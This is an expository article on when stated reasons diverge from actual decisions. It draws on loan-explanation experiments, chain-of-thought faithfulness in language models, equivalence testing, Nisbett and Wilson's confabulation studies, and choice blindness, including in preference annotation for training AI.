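# When explanations change stated reasons but not decisions

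## What it means for reasons to change while decisions stay the same

Software that advises people on decisions often gives reasons with its advice. A loan reviewer at a bank, for instance, may see a model's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay, with a bar chart showing how much income, credit history and other details contributed to it. The reviewer approves or refuses the loan and then writes a short justification for the file. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to keep these justifications. Under Regulation B, a lender that declines an application must give clear reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022).

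Suppose the bank adds the chart in one branch but not in another. Reviewers who see the chart write about income far more often, yet they approve about the same share of loans as reviewers who don't. An auditor who read only the files would conclude that the branch with the chart had begun to weigh income more heavily, but the approvals would not support that conclusion. The same problem arises with language models, which can also read reasons before they answer and write their own.

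### Decisions, rationales and displays

A decision here is the recorded outcome, such as "approve" in the loan file or a model's final answer. A rationale is the reasons a person or model states for it, such as the reviewer's sentence "income too low for the amount requested" or a tick beside "income" on a form. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) collected both in an experiment on explainable AI (XAI) with 306 participants. Each participant read loan applications described by eleven features, judged whether the applicant was credit worthy, and named the three features that had most influenced the judgment. They did this once unaided and again after seeing an AI's advice and explanations.

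Other studies focus on decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan requests each. They found that explanations based on the applicant's features did not make participants more accurate than other kinds of AI assistance did. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether decisions changed, because a reviewer who corrects one mistake but makes another has changed two decisions and still gets the same score.

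A displayed explanation is a set of reasons that the decision-maker sees before deciding. The bar chart in the loan case is one, and it would still be one if a researcher had made up the bars. It shows feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a single output. In an invented example, a model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying. For one applicant, it adds 15 points for credit history and subtracts 20 for income and 5 for the size of the loan, which gives 50%. SHAP, one of the displays that He and colleagues used, computes such scores with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and these are causal effects only under assumptions that rarely hold. A 20-point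 bar for income therefore does not mean that a higher income would have raised the estimate by 20 points.

Chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. The text looks like a record of the calculation, and many researchers treat it as one. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, Barez and colleagues classed 217 as basing a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

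Such a text is a record only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports the factors that produced the decision, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader, whatever produced the decision. A reviewer who refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode and wrote "income too low" has given a plausible but unfaithful rationale. If the reviewer refused it because they wanted to go home and wrote that, the rationale would be faithful but unconvincing.

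Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness is harmful. They imagine a display that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. So neither a reader's approval nor a user's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because all explanations simplify and none would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

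### What moved someone and what would justify the act

The word "reason" is ambiguous, which matters for anyone who designs a form. Philosophers separate normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be why the Chancellor introduced it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but not the one she acted on.

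A reviewer can fill in the "reason for decision" box on a loan form with either a justification for the decision or an account of what led to it. A reviewer who takes the box to ask what counts against the loan may look at the chart and write "low income". That answer can be honest and correct even if something else in the file settled the matter, because a low income does count against a loan. When reviewers read the box this way, changing the display can change the justifications they give without making them say anything false about themselves. An auditor who treats those justifications as accounts of how the decisions were made is misreading them.

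Other reasons explain an act even though they did not count in its favour and the agent never considered them. A reviewer might refuse a middling application because the three before it were excellent. Faithfulness concerns whatever produced the decision, so it covers such factors too, but a reviewer probably could not report one without having noticed it.

### Four possible results

An experimenter who assigns reviewers at random to different displays, and records both what they decide and what they write, can get four results.

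| Rationales | Decisions | What it would look like in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Stay the same | More reviewers cite income; approvals hold steady (a reasons-only shift) |
| Stay the same | Change | Approvals fall; reviewers cite what they cited before and never mention the display (a decision-only shift) |
| Change | Change | Approvals fall and more reviewers cite income |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The chart makes no visible difference |

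When both decisions and stated reasons change, reviewers may have refused more loans because they gave income more weight. But a chart full of red bars could also have made them more cautious in general and separately prompted them to mention income. A change in decisions alone casts more doubt on the stated reasons, because the experimenter knows of something that altered the outcome but finds no sign of it in them.

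A study has to record both decisions and stated reasons to place its result in the table. When a chart changes people's reasons but not their decisions, the result looks the same as if nobody had read the chart in a study that records only decisions, and as if the chart had changed people's minds in a study that records only reasons.

### Three readings of a reasons-only shift

One possibility is that reviewers reached the same decision for a different reason. Many applications are weak, or strong, in several respects. A reviewer who used to refuse an application for its poor credit history may refuse it for its low income when the chart is on the screen, and the new rationale is then faithful. Barez and colleagues review evidence that language models can also reach one answer through several internal pathways. For example, a model still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted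 from its reasoning about the square root of 144. If the reasons behind reviewers' decisions really have changed, the decisions should start to change on applications where income favors one outcome and everything else favors the other. An experiment that uses only clear-cut applications would not show this.

Alternatively, reviewers may have decided as they always had and borrowed the reason afterwards to fill in the box, producing a post-hoc rationale. Such a rationale can be accurate by luck, and its author need not be lying, since experiments on confabulation show that people can give sincere but wrong accounts of why they chose. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a check for language models' explanations of human choices, which is whether a narrator who knew the outcome but had no access to its source could have produced the same text. If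 so, the text is evidence of an ability to write rationales, but not of where the decision came from. A justification that repeats the factor with the longest bar on a chart clearly fails this check, though that doesn't prove the reviewer borrowed the reason. To tell whether the reviewer borrowed it or reached the same decision by a new route, an experimenter has to manipulate the stated reason itself and see whether the decision changes.

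The remaining possibility is that the measurement was misleading because participants guessed what the researcher hoped to see and responded accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A chart with one long bar makes the hoped-for answer fairly easy to guess. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies and found that such hints shifted results towards the hypothesis by a small amount on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. However, the effect expected in a new study ranged from a large shift towards the hypothesis to a moderate shift away from it.

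In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% believed the hypothesis was about large gifts, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The first group gave an average of 35 cents and the second gave 32, a difference well within chance. A moral judgment and a rating of attitudes towards a group did not change detectably either. These results make demand effects a weaker objection to online studies than many psychologists assume. They do not rule out the objection here, because Woodley and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons, and a reviewer can tick "income" without consequences for anyone. However,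 the moral judgments also had no consequences, and they did not detectably change.

A yes-or-no decision can also be too coarse to show a change in judgment. Suppose a reviewer approves any applicant who seems more likely than not to repay. If a chart lowers the reviewer's estimate from 80% to 55%, the judgment has changed a lot, but the recorded decision is still an approval. Finer measures can show such a change. He and colleagues asked for confidence along with each decision, and real lenders also set loan amounts and terms, which can change even when the approval doesn't.

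Finally, the study may have had too few participants to detect a real change in decisions. This problem is common, and simple arithmetic can check for it.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher gives the same loan application to 200 reviewers, who each decide alone. Half of them see a chart with income as its longest bar, and the other half see no chart.

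| | No chart | Chart | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the loan | 62% | 61% | −1 point | −14.5 to +12.5 points |
| Cite income | 25% | 55% | +30 points | +17 to +43 points |

The intervals come from the standard error of a difference between two proportions. For approvals it is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points either side of the observed difference (13.5 before rounding down). The same calculation for citations of income gives a margin of 13 points around a difference of 30.

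The change in reasons is therefore clear, because its interval lies far from zero. The evidence that decisions stayed the same is much weaker. The data are compatible with the chart cutting approvals by 14 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to applicants, or raising them by 12. The study was also unlikely to detect a sizeable effect. If the chart truly lowered approvals from 62% to 52%, an experiment with 100 reviewers per group would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. The figures do support the claim that the chart changed citations of income more than it changed approvals.

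Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding wrongly took it to mean there was no effect. This error is serious when researchers claim that reasons changed but decisions did not, because the second half of that claim is a null result.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher first fixes the smallest effect that would matter, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the smallest effect size of interest. Suppose the bank would not care about a change in approvals of less than 5 points in either direction. The usual procedure, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, set out, then runs two one-sided tests. One starts from the assumption that the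 chart raised approvals by 5 points or more, the other from the assumption that it lowered them by at least as much. Only if the data reject both may the researcher conclude that any effect is too small to matter. In practice this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies wholly between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error.)

In the loan example, the 90% interval runs from about −12 to +10 points, so the test fails. This doesn't show that the chart affected approvals, since the ordinary test found no difference either. Tomek and colleagues call such data inconclusive. With approval rates near 62% and 100 reviewers per group, the 90% interval is more than 22 points wide, so no result could have fit within the permitted range of 10 points. With the same one-point difference, the study would have needed roughly 800 reviewers per group to pass.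 A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of passing if the chart had no effect on approvals would need about 1,600 per group.

The choice of 5 points is a judgment, and a bank that could accept a change of 15 points would pass the test on the existing data. The researcher should therefore choose and justify the figure before seeing the results. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes an alternative, the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of plausible effects. It also requires a judgment, about which effects were plausible beforehand.

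Passing an equivalence test would remove the worry about sample size but not rule out the other interpretations. Reviewers could still have reached the same decision by a different route, taken their stated reason from the explanation, or changed their judgment in a way that a yes-or-no answer didn't show. The test would also cover only the overall approval rate. If, among 100 reviewers, the chart led ten to approve who would otherwise have refused and eleven to refuse who would otherwise have approved, the approval rate would fall by one percentage point even though 21 reviewers had decided differently. The two-stage design of He and colleagues can detect such reversals because each person decides before and after seeing the display, but people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

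## The identical stockings and the limits of knowing why one chose

In the 1970s, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to judge the quality of some clothing. They report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that they had first tried to influence people's judgments by changing how the garments smelled. That failed, but they unexpectedly found that the garments' position had a large effect. The shoppers' explanations of their choices became some of the best-known evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something.

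### Stockings and detergent

In shops, under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers showed 52 passersby a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They asked which pair was the best quality, and then why. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. In a similar survey with four different nightgowns, the 378 people asked also favored the garment on the right.

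No shopper mentioned position unprompted. When interviewers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all the shoppers denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson do not tabulate the reasons shoppers gave, but they name knit, sheerness and weave as features that seem like plausible reasons for liking stockings. The pairs were identical, so they did not differ in any of these.

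This is a decision-only shift, since the shoppers' choices depended on position but they didn't mention it in their stated reasons. Language models can produce the same pattern when a cue in the prompt changes their answer. The study had no control group, so the benchmark is the even split expected if position made no difference. A quarter of shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair even then, so the result shows that position influenced the group but doesn't identify which shoppers it influenced.

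In another experiment, which did have a control group, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs, some chosen to prompt particular answers in a later word-association task. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the intended answer rose from 10% without the cue to 20% with it.

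Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports did not match the pairs' actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, while for one, 2.4 times as many students reported an effect as had probably been influenced.

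The percentages also don't rule out that some of the students' explanations were right. If 10% say "Tide" without a cue and 20% with one, about half of the cued students who said it would probably have said it anyway. Even for the rest, having a mother who used Tide may have been part of the cause. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their cues may have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that another factor may have mattered more.

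### The argument from missed influences

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people overlook things that affected them, credit things that did not, and make the same mistakes as outsiders who are guessing. They conclude that people asked why they chose something usually infer a plausible cause from theories common in their culture, and that looking inward contributes little. On this view, when an answer is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case.

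The first part of the argument depends on having identified the real influence. In their review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) object that position itself may not have caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers may have compared the stockings from left to right, moving on to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Because the four pairs were identical, this rule would always lead to the rightmost one. A shopper who followed it could sincerely deny that position mattered, because her rule was about quality, even though the order of inspection determined which pair she chose. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers carried over a habit of looking around before choosing.

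This explains the denials better than it explains the reasons. If shoppers were following such a rule, they could have said so, but they said their pair was better. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks argues that identical goods give nobody a reason to prefer one, so asking for a reason invites confabulation and any answer about quality has to be wrong. On this view, drawing conclusions about ordinary choices from the stockings would be like judging color vision by testing it in dim light. The philosopher concedes that a better experiment, in which people do have a reason and the researcher knows what it is, would be very hard to design.

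*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent defense of introspection, holds that critics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might accurately describe how she looked from one pair to the next and came to prefer the last, without knowing what produced the preference. The defense may be a good one, but it doesn't help someone who reads a rationale to find out what caused a decision.

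Shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, go further and conclude that the evidence as a whole does not hold up once demand effects are taken into account. This objection is strongest when an interviewer asks a stranger an odd question face to face, and weaker for the word-pair experiment, where admitting that a memorized word had come to mind would hardly have embarrassed anyone.

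Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at this, because most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did have one. Still, we can't infer from these cases how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life.

### Influences that were not there

To show that people also report influences that had no effect, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. Removing either description changed the passage's average rating for emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said it had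 increased the impact.

In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor or while the picture was out of focus. Neither distraction detectably changed their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Most of the students with the blurred picture correctly said that it had made no difference. This was the only reasonably accurate set of reports in the series.

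These are null results, though the Updike difference was at least very small. The description of the crib could still have made the story more harrowing for some readers and distracted others. The question was also peculiar, because students could answer it from memory only if they remembered reading the story both with and without that description.

### What outside observers guess

The third and most original part of the argument is that if people can inspect the causes of their judgments, they should describe those causes better than someone who has only heard about the situation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, described in the 1977 paper, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee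 at the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions such as how someone's attractiveness would influence how much they liked her. The actual effect of a factor was the difference in average ratings between participants whose file included it and those whose file did not.

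| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, for which the culture has clear rules about what should count, and observers did just as well there (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, under which a correct report counts as evidence only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

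The correlations are less decisive than they look, because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. If the five points are treated as an ordinary sample, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also discards what individuals may have known about themselves. If one reader liked the applicant because she was attractive and another was unaffected by her looks, both could report this correctly and the averages would not show it.

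Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argue that the study used inappropriate statistical tests and that a reanalysis gives clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They also object that Nisbett and Wilson's position cannot be falsified, because wrong reports count as a failure of access and correct ones as lucky theorizing. The objection is fair to Nisbett and Wilson's broader claims, but the observer test could prove them wrong, since participants could outperform the observers.

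Matching answers on this test do not prove that nobody introspected, because someone who remembers being impressed by a degree and someone who assumes that degrees impress people will give the same answer. Adair and Spinner call the comparison confounded.

### What a person can remember of a decision

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) offer a different reply, based on memory. They propose that people can report what they attended to if it is still in short-term memory or if they can retrieve it later. Thinking aloud during a task draws directly on short-term memory, but answering a question afterwards may not, especially after a delay. If the question is broad, or asks about something people never attended to, they will fill the gap by inference.

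By this standard, many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were bad ones. Some were about why people had behaved differently from the average participant, although nobody had compared themselves with the average while acting. Others were about what would have happened under different conditions. Smith and Miller make a closely related objection, that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them inaccessible to participants. An experimenter finds an effect by comparing groups, but each participant has been in only one of them.

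Ericsson and Simon cite much better results from tasks in which people sorted cards and stated their rule or reason as they went. In one study, the reasons were consistent with the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But a reason can fit a choice without having produced it. The tasks were also simple and involved little more than following a stated rule.

The two sides read one classic experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps reported the hint, while those who didn't report it had experienced the solution as a single step. This suggests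 the hint had passed through memory too briefly for these people to report it. But Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped. Poor memory explains why they forgot the real cause, but they also supplied a false one, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts.

### A modern version of the observer test

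*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that avoids several of these problems. In three experiments, each with roughly 240 people in the analysis, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. The options varied on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices.

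The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home experiments and 0.57 for the movies. About half the participants in the home experiments had relied on a single attribute, which made reporting easy, but excluding them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Those who had used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who had not.

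Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The participants were more accurate than the observers, so they passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, even though these observers were better informed than Nisbett and Wilson's.

That is strong evidence against the claim that people generally don't know their own reasons, but it doesn't settle how they know them. Someone who has always hated traffic could report that before seeing any homes, and Nisbett and Wilson had recommended collecting such advance reports as a control. The experiment also listed the attributes that might matter, and position on the screen was not among them, so the results are little help in judging whether people notice unlisted influences.

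Nisbett and Wilson and their critics both accept that people know a good deal about the content of their thoughts, including what they attended to, how they felt and what they planned. Ericsson and Simon note that this is almost exactly what their own model says people can report. A report of process, meaning how one thing led to another, is weaker evidence because it usually involves a causal judgment. If a loan reviewer writes that she noticed the applicant's low income, there is fairly good reason to believe her. If she writes that low income decided the matter, she may be right, but she may also be inferring it from her training. Nisbett and Wilson expected such inferences to be reasonably accurate for people who apply explicit rules, such as university admissions officials. An auditor can often use an accurate inference, but it may be wrong in the unusual case where the rule did not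 drive the decision.

### A hand that chose and a voice that explained

A starker example comes from patients with severe epilepsy, which surgeons sometimes treat by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe showing a different picture to each half of one such patient's brain. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken claw, and the right saw a snowy scene. From a set of pictures in full view, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

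Here the experimenters knew what had prompted the patient to choose the shovel, and that the speaking hemisphere had not seen that prompt. The patient still explained the choice at once, with no sign of doubt. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter. The case proves that someone can explain a choice fluently and sincerely without access to its cause, but not that people with intact brains usually lack that access. However, experimenters have also led healthy people to defend a choice they never made.

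### Whether an invented reason can be useful

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that reasons composed after the fact can be worth having even when they don't describe why the person acted. In "Rationalization is rational" (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman observes that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do, without any reasoning about beliefs and goals. They often contain useful information that reasoning cannot reach directly. When people rationalize, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible and then adopt them. Suppose someone always soaks beans before cooking because her family did, and concludes that soaking must make them easier to digest. That belief was not why she soaked them, but it may be true, and she can now use it in planning other meals.

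This only works if whatever produced the behavior was responding to something worth knowing. A shopper who picks the rightmost stockings and concludes that they have a finer weave has learned something false. Cushman needs the good cases to outweigh cases like hers, and whether they do is an empirical question. Coming up with reasons can also do harm. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often can't say exactly why they like something, such as a Monet painting, so they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. In their experiment, students who had to think about their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Those students reasoned before they chose, whereas Cushman is concerned with reasoning after an action, but such reasons could mislead people in either case.

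The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti makes a more modest case in "Stranger than Fiction" (2018). She accepts that everyday confabulation is poorly grounded and often produces false beliefs, but argues that a person who cannot discover the real cause of a choice may still gain from explaining it. The explanation lets her see the choice as her own and fit it with her other preferences, and it gives other people something to discuss or dispute. If a shopper says she chose a pair for its weave, a friend can look at the weave and disagree.

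An honest "I don't know" would also start a conversation, and it would leave the question open. People who already have an explanation may stop looking for the real cause, and then they are unlikely to fix it. Nisbett and Wilson mention insomniacs who blamed their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated bedroom.

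## People and models defending a choice they did not make

The stockings study could not identify which shoppers had been influenced by position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to test individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained the choice as if they had made it. The researchers called this choice blindness.

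### The swapped photographs

In one experiment, 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then laid the pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some rounds, the participant had to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the pairs, however, the experimenter had hidden a copy of each face behind the other picture and used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had turned down.

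The researchers excluded two participants who saw through a badly performed trick, leaving 354 swaps to analyze. Participants spotted 46 of them (13%) at the time. Including the swaps that people later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no detectable difference. When the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the swaps.

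Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no significant difference between the two sets in emotion, detail or certainty. After a swap, people were no more likely to be lost for words or to laugh, and their explanations were about as long. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the explanations.

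Some explanations fit only the face the participant had not chosen. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he picked her for her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, such as praise for her smile when the woman in the photograph on the table looked solemn. Many remarks, like "she has a nice face", would fit anyone.

The dark-hair explanations show that a person can give reasons for a decision they did not make. The participant had already chosen the other woman, who was blonde, so dark hair cannot have been the reason. Because the swap came after the decision, the experiment could change only the stated reasons, and it did not test whether reasons shown beforehand would affect a decision.

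Johansson and colleagues found that people explained choices they had not made much as they explained choices they had. This does not show that people make up their ordinary explanations, a possibility the researchers raise, because a true account and a false one can sound alike. It does mean that an auditor should be wary of treating a confident, detailed justification as more faithful than a hesitant one.

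### Reversed opinions and later choices

Choice blindness occurs with food and drink as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

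In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some were general principles and others concerned current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. As the participant turned the pages, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of two statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

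Participants then read these answers aloud and explained them. They corrected slightly under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the statement, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters, who did not know the original ratings, judged which side each explanation supported. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

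Defending a swapped choice can also affect what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with new participants and then showed them all the pairs again without swaps. One group rated the faces between the two rounds and another did not. A third group did not have to explain anything and instead looked at one of the two faces for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen.

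| What participants did between the two choices | Chose the same face again after receiving their own choice | Chose the same face again after receiving the other face |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the choice and rated both faces | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Explained the choice | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| Only looked at the face | 88.3% | 78.3% |

The figures for swapped choices include swaps that people noticed. Among those in the first group who had not noticed, only 43.8% returned to their original choice. That number is harder to interpret, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to switch anyway. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% avoids this problem because the experimenters chose at random which pairs to swap. The evidence that looking at a face wasn't enough is weaker, because the difference between 61.6% and 78.3% only just reached statistical significance,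 in a test that treated each person's three choices as independent.

So a stated reason that played no part in one choice may still influence the next. A loan reviewer who takes "low income" from a chart to justify one refusal, for example, might give income more weight in the following file. However, everyone who falsely believed they had chosen a face also had to explain why, so the study does not show whether the belief or the explanation changed their preference. False beliefs can also have the opposite effect. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences.

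### Annotators comparing AI answers

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested these comparisons for choice blindness. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of AI answers and explained half of their choices. For four of these, the explanation page showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the worker's choice, and the answer the worker had actually chosen was no longer on the screen.

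In one case, a worker judged two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The worker praised this swapped answer as specific and accurate.

Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so Wu counts 91% as undetected. The explanations fall into four groups:

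| What the explanation contained | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 (9%) | The worker says this is not the answer they selected |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
| Details from the original answer | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original answer contained |
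| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The 91% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often people made up reasons for the wrong answer. They clearly did so for 21% of the swaps. More often, they described the answer they had chosen, which Wu takes as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that some workers formed a reason when choosing and typed it while barely looking at the new page. Their explanations could then accurately describe the original decision, despite being attached to the wrong answer.

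*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) counted a swap as detected whenever the explanation clearly referred to the original choice. By that rule, Wu's workers could have detected as many as 87 of the 200 swaps (43.5%).

The categories are also somewhat uncertain. Language models did the initial sorting, Wu checked it by hand, and a second review moved 13 explanations out of the group that matched the swapped answer. Wu sorted only the explanations that followed a swap. Sorting the others too would have shown how often an explanation seems to match the wrong answer by chance.

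Wu argues that choice blindness threatens the data used to train models. To test the effect of bad data, Wu deliberately reversed some recorded preferences in a training set. Reversing 10% lowered a standard accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers could easily miss the damage. But this does not show that choice blindness produces wrong preferences. In ordinary annotation, the system records the worker's click and nobody swaps the answers afterwards, so the experiment is better evidence about the written explanations than about the clicks.

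### What people notice but do not mention

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Someone who notices a swap may stay quiet out of politeness, or because they assume they made a mistake. Eleven of Wu's 50 workers objected to at least one swap, but another nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire about the task afterwards.

Grassi and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how common this is. In the first, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their 30 choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked few other pairs. In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. They objected to 60% of the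 swaps but later identified only 29% of the rest. In both experiments, participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, were larger after a swap even when the participants said nothing about it.

Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected to the wrong pictures. Nine of them explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. They were not confabulating, because they knew they had not chosen it. But their reasons had as little to do with their decisions as confabulated ones would, and an auditor who read only the transcripts would have been misled in the same way.

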